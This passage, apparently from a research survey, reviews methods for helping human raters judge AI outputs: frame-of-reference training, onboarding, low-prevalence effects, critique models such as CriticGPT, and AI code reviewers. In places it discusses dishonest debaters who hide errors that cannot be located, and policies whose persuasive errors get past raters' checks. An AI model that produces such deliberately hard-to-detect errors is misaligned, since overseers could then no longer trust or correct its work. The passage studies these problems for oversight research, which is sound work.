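Early courses on rating employees taught managers to avoid specific errors, such as being too lenient or giving one employee similar marks for everything. In a 1980 experiment by John Bernardin and Earl Pence, this training reduced those errors but made the ratings less accurate. Some employees really are good at everything, so a rater who avoids uniform marks will misjudge them. The rater in the previous section who learned to reject precise statistics would make the same kind of mistake.

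Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard. Trainers define each aspect of performance, show examples of good and bad work, let people practise, and explain how their ratings differ from those of experts. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that this made ratings more accurate, and a 2012 update by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found a smaller gain. Accuracy here means closeness to expert ratings, so raters wouldn't normally improve it just by becoming harsher. However, the test uses the same standard that the training teaches. The results therefore support explaining gold labels to raters, but they don't show that raters would notice a kind of fault that the explanations never mentioned.

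Other researchers have taught people where a particular AI tends to fail, which they call onboarding. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people performed with and without an AI's advice. An algorithm grouped similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and new participants learned these descriptions as rules for when to use or ignore the AI.

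One task was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. People scored 78.5% alone and the AI scored 79.0%. People who had the AI's advice scored 77.2% without onboarding and 82.6% with it, a statistically significant improvement of 5.4 points. Onboarding with groups of cases from a different algorithm raised the score to 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement, so practice with the task probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

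Greater suspicion of the AI doesn't explain the higher accuracy either, because participants chose to use the AI's answer more often after onboarding (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%). They also took less time per image. Mozannar and colleagues don't separate missed traffic lights from false sightings, so d′ can't be calculated, but the rise in both accuracy and use of the AI suggests that participants became better at judging when to rely on it.

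The second task was closer to a rater's work. Participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. They scored 75.0% without onboarding and 74.4% with it. The researchers think onboarding may have had little room to help because the model was much more accurate than the participants, who scored only 52.8% alone, and its explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain. A persuasive error typically lacks such a warning. Knowing that a model is weak in a subject also does little to help people who don't know the subject.

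Even when onboarding works, people may not learn the lesson. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants studied examples chosen to reveal where an AI failed. About half correctly identified its area of weakness, and they performed better than the rest. They may have just been more attentive, but the result is a reason to state the rule in words and ask raters to apply it, rather than leaving them to infer it.

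### When errors are rare

Raters in training need many wrong answers to practise on, but when they rate a good policy they may see very few. Research on visual search suggests that this rarity could make errors easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

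The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one attempt increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It alternated longer periods without feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback.

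This looks like a change in how suspicious people were. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, explains that the bursts led people to expect more targets and so become readier to report one, and that they stayed readier when targets became rare again. Falsely telling people that they had missed some targets had a similar effect.

Such a shift can make a rater reject many more good outputs. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.81 judges 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Because errors are rare, the rater has become trusting, and catches 4 of them while rejecting about 20 good outputs. A short period of practice then moves the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves. The rater now catches 8 errors but rejects about 180 good outputs. That might be worthwhile in a safety review, where someone can recheck everything the rater rejects, but not if each rejection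 went straight into the training data.

A test at the end of a course can therefore be misleading. If half the test items are wrong, raters will expect errors and probably catch more than they will at work. A fairer test would include long runs of mostly correct outputs. Seeded items can raise the share of errors that raters see during ordinary work, but only slightly at the rates in the previous section's example. If one task in 20 is seeded, half the seeded items are wrong, and 1% of the policy's own outputs are wrong, raters will see errors in about 3.5% of tasks.

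It is also uncertain whether seeding would improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly stubborn. Seeded items are still useful for measuring raters' performance, but they may not keep raters alert.

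All of this evidence comes from searching images or scenes, often in a few seconds. Checking a long argument is different, and a rater who has to open every source may be less affected by expectations. The effect would matter most where raters decide how hard to look.

### Patterns missing from the training

None of these experiments taught people to recognise some patterns of failure and then tested them on different ones. Clerc and colleagues came closest, since the workshop exercises covered different subjects from the science test. Students carried over the habit of asking follow-up questions, at least for two days, but the workshop had taught that habit directly and the test gave them an obvious chance to use it. Mozannar and colleagues tested people on new images from the same collection, with the same AI, so the rules they had learned still applied.

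A broad habit, such as opening the source or restating an argument step by step, seems more likely than a list of warning signs to carry over to other kinds of error, though nobody has tested this on raters. A rater who has practised opening sources to catch invented citations might also notice a real quotation that doesn't support the claim. That practice would not obviously help them catch a program that fails on unusual inputs.

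Existing methods are enough to test this directly. Researchers could randomly assign raters to a course on two or three patterns of persuasive error, a general warning that the policy makes mistakes, or no training. All raters would judge the same new outputs, some right and some wrong, including a kind of persuasive error the course had left out. Comparing the trained group with the group that got only a warning would show how much of any gain comes from suspicion. As with seeded items, each group would need to judge a few hundred wrong outputs of each kind. Repeating the test a month later, with errors as rare as they are in ordinary work, would show whether raters still used the checks.

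## Critique models trained on human-written critiques

Besides training raters, a developer can give them a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique that points out errors in the answer. The rater then checks the claimed errors, which is often easier than finding them.

### Checking an error instead of finding it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) developed the method at OpenAI and described it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One of their examples is a story summary in which soldiers come to take a girl's mother in the winter of 1990. Without help, a rater has to compare the summary with a passage of several pages. The critic wrote that the soldiers took her father, so the rater could search for "father" and read a few lines.

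The difference is clearer in some puzzles. Saunders and colleagues gave models lists of conditions such as "g is true, or f is false, or d is true" and asked them to make each letter true or false so that every condition held. Finding a solution can take a long search, but a critique of a wrong answer only has to name one condition that fails, which anyone can check by looking up three letters. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, in which picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it.

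The method assumes that raters can judge a critique more reliably than they can judge the answer, and that the critique covers the errors that matter. If a critique claims that a program misuses an obscure library, a rater who doesn't know the library has to trust the critic. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle with such claims and may also overlook important problems that the critique leaves out. To save time, the annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on AI judges, reviewed only work in which a judge had flagged something. The dataset is therefore better at measuring how many of the judges' objections are right than how many errors the judges miss.

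The assumption also fails when nobody can say where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which two people argued for opposing answers to physics questions in front of a judge. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They illustrate this with a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody can find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the opponent can't say which without finding a factor. A critic can then only object that there is an error somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a rater who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes later theoretical work in which this remains a problem for existing debate methods.

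Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption on people. (This is a different team from the one behind the RLHF experiment.) They had 32 graduates work on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered alone, some saw two earlier answers, and some saw two answers and two critiques of them. In school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for those who saw answers, and 91% for those who also saw critiques. However, the last group could draw on four other people's work. A majority vote among five people answering alone got 82%, which reduces the last group's advantage from 24 points to 9. In the other subjects, its advantage over a vote was only 2 to 5 points. With 64 questions per subject, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, though all five favoured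 critiques.

The same people then worked with a model's answers on harder questions. On their own, they got 44% of the mathematics questions right. This rose to 69% after they saw two answers from a large model, and to 70% after they also saw the model's critiques. On an English test, adding the critiques lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%. With a smaller model, critiques added 3 percentage points in mathematics and 8 in English. Seeing the answers helped a lot, but it is unclear whether the critiques helped further.

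### Teaching a model to critique

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries that cover one aspect of a text. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about roughly 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. In one example, the passage was a story about a quiet king, and the question was about the story's setting. The researchers then created four more tasks based on each summary.

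| Task | What the model receives | What it writes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Judge the answer | Question and answer | Yes, it has a flaw |
| Critique | Question and answer | It should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | Question, answer and critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revise | Question, answer and critique | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

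People did each task by hand, and the model learned to imitate them. The training set included about 15,000 human critiques of these summaries and another 19,000 from related tasks. The researchers collected the data in rounds so that people could critique the model's summaries and later judge its critiques. A single model learned all five tasks, so any knowledge it had for writing summaries was also available for writing critiques. Unlike the policies in earlier sections, it had no reinforcement learning stage.

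When asked for a critique, the model had to write one even if the summary was perfect. It also judged separately, yes or no, whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful, and the researchers could use the probabilities from these judgements to filter or rank critiques. Many critiques were still trivial. For one summary about human rights policy, all five distinct critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two suggested the wrong correction.

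### What raters found with help

In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people asked to include a serious flaw that would be hard to spot. The last group of summaries therefore contained deliberately persuasive errors, and their writers recorded the intended flaw. Six raters worked on each question, with one rater who had critiques and one who didn't for each type of summary. The passages were longer than those used in training, to make assistance more valuable.

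Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, but edited only 15% of those they adopted. There was no time limit.

In one misleading summary, Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents offences "by the judges and ministry staff", where the honest version had "the police service". The rater without help listed two omissions but missed this error. The rater with help adopted a critique of the sentence about judges.

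Across all three types of summary, raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but they also found more major flaws and more inaccuracies.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw in a misleading summary | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws found per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of raters' objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
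| Found any flaw in a summary by the model | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is a relative increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction describes it as 50%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, which implies roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries. The 18-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the intended flaws.

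The share of valid objections hardly changed, which suggests that raters weren't simply accepting whatever the critic wrote. But raters made more objections in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged which objections were valid, and they knew the texts well but could make mistakes.

These results don't establish that raters got better at telling good summaries from flawed ones. Every misleading summary had a flaw, so the experiment measured how many errors raters caught but not how many good summaries they would have rejected. The model's summaries had no gold labels, so their lower ratings could reflect better detection, harsher standards or both. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

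An earlier trial was closer to the work raters do for RLHF. Raters compared answers, and the researchers treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques improved raters' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques improved it slightly, which could have been chance, although raters worked faster with them. The standard was weak because a rater who used a critique to catch an error that the five people had missed would have been marked wrong. The team dropped this design because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect.

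The task was also fairly easy, as raters took about six minutes per summary with or without critiques. This left little room for critiques to save time. Critics might be more useful on harder material, but their critiques would also be harder to check.

### Larger models as writers and critics

A critic has to improve as the policy improves. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Some of that difference must reflect better summaries, but even among summaries in which raters had found a flaw, those from stronger models were harder for a critic to fault. The stronger models were also better critics, and this gain outweighed the added difficulty, so they were more likely to write a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries.

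The researchers saw no strong reason to treat this as a general law. The pattern was less consistent on puzzles and other artificial tasks, and they didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. Later studies also found that critics improve with size. In *CriticBench* (2024), models with more than 13 billion parameters did better than guessing, and McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics missed fewer of the bugs people had planted in code.

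The other half of the finding has held up too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had found a similar change in models' arguments after RLHF.

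Using a stronger critic only partly solved this problem. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but on hard mathematics problems their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that the models often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. In 39% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, their own answer contained a mistake. A critic that works this way would give raters confident objections to correct solutions. The experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, and measured their verdicts, not how their critiques affected people.

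*Hard2Verify* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had got right. That is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would make the two shares equal without checking anything.

Developers might want to use a small critic to check a larger model. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of a model ten times its size, but less than it improved those of smaller models. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) was trained on programming tasks and then judged answers from the more capable GPT-4o in several fields. The critic's verdicts were correct 64.3% of the time, so a rater who relied on them would often be misled.

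### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

A critic may recognise that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. A flaw that the critic detects but leaves out of its critique doesn't help the rater, so Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities, which they called generation, discrimination and critique.

The researchers measured the model's generation, discrimination and critique abilities by the quality of the answers each produced. For generation, they took a single answer from the model. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and made a yes-or-no judgement about whether each had a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer it rated less likely to have one. For critique, the model critiqued each of two answers, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

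Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and writes two independent answers to each. Both are right for 36% of questions, and exactly one is right for 48%. If the model's judgement picks the right answer in 75% of these mixed pairs, the discrimination score is 36% + 36% = 72%. If its critiques lead to the right answer in only 60% of mixed pairs, the critique score is 36% + 29% = 65%. The 7-point gap suggests that the model used information in its judgement that its critiques didn't convey.

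On summaries, models were better at discrimination than at critique. Larger models improved at both, so the gap stayed about the same. Discrimination was also better on the true-or-false puzzles, but critique was better on addition and a reading test.

The method favours critique, because the model can guess at a flaw and a person then checks whether the guess is right. The gap for summaries appeared despite this advantage. Showing people eight critiques of each answer narrowed the gap but didn't close it. However, hidden knowledge about flaws may not explain the whole gap. The model might rate a summary poorly because its style resembles a careless writer's, without having detected any particular mistake. The people who rated the summaries also sometimes missed flaws.

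Later studies have found related gaps. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models rarely pointed out false premises unprompted, but several caught more than 70% of them when told to check. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes models that recognised faulty questions when asked to judge them but otherwise answered as if nothing were wrong. For one question about cards, models calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93 without checking whether the numbers made sense. An instruction to look for errors fixes much of this problem, and critics are always given that instruction, but they must also explain the flaws they detect.

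*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) comes closer to that step. It compares the grammatical knowledge implicit in the probabilities a model gives to sentences with the knowledge it can state when asked. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap between the two fell from 0.473 for the smallest model to 0.070 for the largest in languages with the most training data. This differs from the constant gap for summaries, but saying whether a sentence is grammatical is much easier than explaining what is wrong with a long answer.

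Researchers have also begun to score a model's reasons separately from its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares a model's written reasons with a checklist drawn from human experts' comments. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar checklist to evaluate models trained on human critiques, giving credit for matching points and lowering the score for unmatched points in either the critique or the checklist. A critique that makes five points, three of which match a human list of four, scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.67. This method can expose a critic that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. But if a critic finds a real error that the experts missed, its score falls because the point has no match on the checklist.

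## CriticGPT and critics trained on planted bugs

Planting an error avoids part of this problem, because the person who plants it knows what a critique should mention. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, which wrote the file-path critique in an earlier section, largely on planted errors. McAleese and colleagues had people rate CriticGPT's own critiques and trained it with RLHF, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT, whereas Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic to imitate critiques that people wrote. Nearly all the answers CriticGPT critiqued came from ChatGPT's training data, and at least half the lines in each were Python.

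### Planting and rating

Contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers added subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to run a critic on each altered program and check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

That rule is less demanding than it sounds. A critic that catches a particular bug 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of missing it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³), and the team didn't enforce the rule strictly. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to spot. The team gave contractors a newer critic twice during the project, so the contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

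The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program: three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor used a scale from 1 to 7 to answer these questions:

- Does it point out the planted bug?
- Does it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick, or a problem that doesn't exist?
- How concise is it?
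- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors usually rated their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did, though they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful than their own description. Token counts in the paper's appendix imply that the training data contained about 13,000 answers and 45,000 model-written critiques.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings. They then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to score well on the reward model. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, but CriticGPT's later training used less computing power.

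### What a planted bug can settle

Contractors find critiques of ordinary answers hard to rate because they may not be able to verify a claim or notice what a critique left out. They may also prefer a critique for its style. Many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so critiques of them are of little use for training the critic.

A contractor who planted a bug can check each critique for it. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, although that comparison used GPT-4 instead of human raters.

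The contractor knows that one line is wrong because they changed it, but they have to judge a complaint about any other line as an ordinary rater would. Planted bugs are therefore a reliable test of whether a critic misses errors, but a much weaker test of whether it invents them.

Invented errors can be hard to spot. In an encryption program written by a person, CriticGPT reported that the code never checked the authentication tag, which would reveal whether someone had altered a message. It also reported that the code imported a library as "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome", and so risked a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which.

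The complaint about the tag identifies a real weakness. The other comment is right that the two libraries can clash but wrong about the name, because "Crypto" is the newer library's usual name. The comments sound equally expert, and a rater who didn't know the library would have to read its documentation to tell which one contains the mistake.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques often described bugs that a yes-or-no judgement missed, whereas Saunders and colleagues had found that a model's yes-or-no judgements of summaries contained information its critiques left out.

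### Searching for a better critique

A critic can catch more bugs just by making more claims, much as a rater can catch more errors by rejecting more answers. But the extra claims also make the critique more likely to include an invented bug. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off after training.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, which are quotations from the answer, each followed by a comment. The search works like this:

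1. The software starts the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, which forces the critic to quote something and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software adds another highlight marker to each of the two, and the critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new candidates. The software again keeps the best two.
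4. After three rounds of continuations, there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The researchers write this as 4 × (2 × 3 + 1).
5. The software picks the candidate with the highest value of: reward + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a reward of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.05, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. Raising the modifier to 0.15 puts the longer one ahead, 1.45 to 1.30. The reward model still limits padding, because adding a poor comment lowers the reward.

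The researchers tried four modifiers, which gave CriticGPT averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the setting that averages four for their main results. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's. A developer can change the modifier without retraining the critic, but nobody knows which setting produces the best training data. Finding out would require a separate round of labelling and policy training for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

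### Results on planted and natural bugs

The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs kept out of the training data and on natural bugs, which an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code and look things up. The researchers think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bug was hard. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. A rough extrapolation suggests that matching CriticGPT's detection rate by making ChatGPT larger would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining.

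The advantage was smaller on natural bugs. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which the table widens to approximately 95%.

| Critiques compared, on natural bugs | How often contractors preferred the first | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or a contractor alone | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

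These percentages count a tie as half a win, so 50% would mean no difference. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted critique. It doesn't measure how often either person judged the code correctly.

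Contractors assisted by CriticGPT received a form already filled in with its comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. The assisted contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments. This was worthwhile because changing the length modifier alone couldn't give CriticGPT the same combination of coverage and accuracy.

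As with the misleading summaries in the previous section, every answer in both test sets had a known flaw, so the results don't show how often assisted contractors would reject good code. The natural set also excludes persuasive errors that fooled the original rater, because a bug entered the set only if that rater noticed it. The planted set contains contractors' imitations of such errors.

Training on planted bugs also left gaps in what the critic learned. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. The researchers attribute this partly to its caution and partly to its smaller training budget. They also found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget caught fewer natural bugs than CriticGPT and made less accurate comments, so what CriticGPT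 learned from planted bugs did carry over to natural ones to some extent.

### Answers already rated "flawless"

To look for errors that raters had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critique described a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the person said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

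The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much critiques help raters, because the two groups contained different answers. The first group consisted of answers CriticGPT had criticized, so it probably contained more faulty ones.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have serious faults. Unaided second raters find 60 of the 80, which gives the 6% in the second check. CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including 60 of the faulty ones, and raters who see its critiques recognise all 60, which gives the 24%. If unaided raters had reviewed the same 250 answers and found three-quarters of the faults, they would have marked down 45, or 18%. In this invented case, 12 points of the gap come from selecting which answers to review and 6 from showing raters the critiques.

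Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes. The raters saw a confident objection, and the experiment had no gold labels to check whether they were right to accept it. A better test would take the answers CriticGPT objected to, show the critique to a random half of the raters, and compare both groups' ratings with gold labels.

The result is more useful as evidence about finding bad labels. If the raters' new judgements are sound, a developer with a fixed budget for second reviews would find about four times as many suspect labels by reviewing the answers CriticGPT objected to as by reviewing answers at random. Focusing on critiques that the reward model scored highly made finding a suspect label even more likely and reduced the number of invented problems. Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they were also outside the critic's training.

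### A test with the right answers

McAleese and colleagues directly measured whether critiques helped people choose a correct program, using competition problems with full test suites. For each problem, they showed contractors one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the one that passed. Contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. They did slightly better with critiques of both solutions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

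The conditions made it hard for the critic to help. It was an early version that made a single attempt at each critique, without the search procedure. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve the problems, so far more computing power was used to write the solutions than to check them. The critic often couldn't spot the bugs in these solutions. A later CriticGPT with more attempts might have done better, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

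The failing programs in this experiment resemble persuasive errors more closely than the natural bugs do, since people had difficulty telling them from correct programs. But unlike the programs in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, they weren't written by a policy trained against raters' checks. Although ChatGPT had gone through RLHF, nobody tested CriticGPT on programs optimised specifically to pass a rater's checks.

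The researchers also didn't train a policy on labels from raters who had CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the labels and the policy, and they warn that this could fail if a critic introduces consistent mistakes of its own. One such mistake appears in their file-path example, where CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing more. If raters often accepted that objection, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to programs with unneeded write access.

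The programs were also short, with answers in the training data averaging fewer than 400 tokens. Training lowered the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks, but the researchers describe it as still quite high.

### Critics that review code for engineers

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 announcement that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its labelling process. It doesn't appear to have published results from that work. The later critics it has described in detail mainly help engineers review pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

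OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presents GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming, including code review. It can look through all the files in a project and run code and tests to check a suspected bug, neither of which CriticGPT could do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. (Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT.) They put accuracy ahead of catching every bug, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Their rule for whether a comment is worth making is that this quantity should be positive:

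P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer comments on a possible bug that would take 60 minutes to fix later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If the bug would take only 20 minutes to fix later, the threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer should therefore report a possible security flaw on weaker evidence than a possible formatting mistake.

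For checks that run automatically while a model is training, Trębacz and colleagues favour the opposite balance, catching as many errors as possible and tolerating more false alarms. A critic that helps raters also supplies training data, but using longer critiques to catch more errors is riskier there because false alarms can mislead the rater. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that raters sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented bug. A false alarm can therefore lead to a wrong label as well as take up a rater's time, and the harm from a wrong label is hard to express in minutes.

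OpenAI's public figures on accuracy come mainly from how engineers respond to the comments. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an engineer may ignore a correct but minor comment or accept a suggestion without checking it.

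Asking experts doesn't fully solve the measurement problem. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge comments on open-source projects, and they rated GPT-5-Codex's comments as incorrect or unimportant less often than GPT-5's. But Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even these engineers found it very hard to judge a comment on code they didn't maintain. Several times, Trębacz had thought a comment on familiar code was wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. Raters with ten minutes for each unfamiliar program would be much less likely to settle such a question.

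Anthropic's code review tool runs several agents in parallel to look for bugs, has them check the findings to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool reported findings in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool.

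Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 52.7% measure different things. A comment that an engineer ignores counts against OpenAI's reviewer, whereas Anthropic's 1% includes only findings that someone marked as wrong. The true share of wrong findings could therefore be well above 1%. Neither figure includes the bugs that the reviewer missed.

### How many defects reviewers miss

Independent benchmarks suggest that AI code reviewers miss many bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs that users had reported in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, which gave 584 pull requests with a known defect. It tested eight review agents running on four models, along with Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer. The best found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

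These bugs complement those in the CriticGPT study. They occurred naturally in code that the projects had accepted, so they probably include many errors that human reviewers overlooked. The benchmark has its own source of error, since three language models judged whether each review had identified the defect.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether models find the problems that human reviewers pointed out in 350 pull requests. Eight leading models found only 15–31% of these problems when they saw just the changed lines. Some of the missed problems may have been matters of taste, and the benchmark gives a model no credit for finding a real bug that the human reviewers missed. Pereira and colleagues criticise human review comments as a noisy basis for benchmarks.

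All eight models did worse when Kumar gave them more of the surrounding code, but Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms with access to the whole project. The results may differ because Kumar supplied a fixed selection of code, while OpenAI's reviewer could search for what it needed and run the program. This suggests that a critic with tools could help raters more than a critic with a longer prompt, though neither study measured the effect on raters.

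These newer systems still face a trade-off between missed and invented errors. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of review agent on two leading models in *CR-Bench*, an earlier version of their benchmark. Agents built to find every hidden problem could bury real findings among false ones. OpenAI's reviewer also made more accurate comments, but caught fewer bugs, when its instructions limited it to the most serious and certain problems. Better models and training can improve both measures, as they did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex, but a developer still has to choose how many doubtful comments to show.

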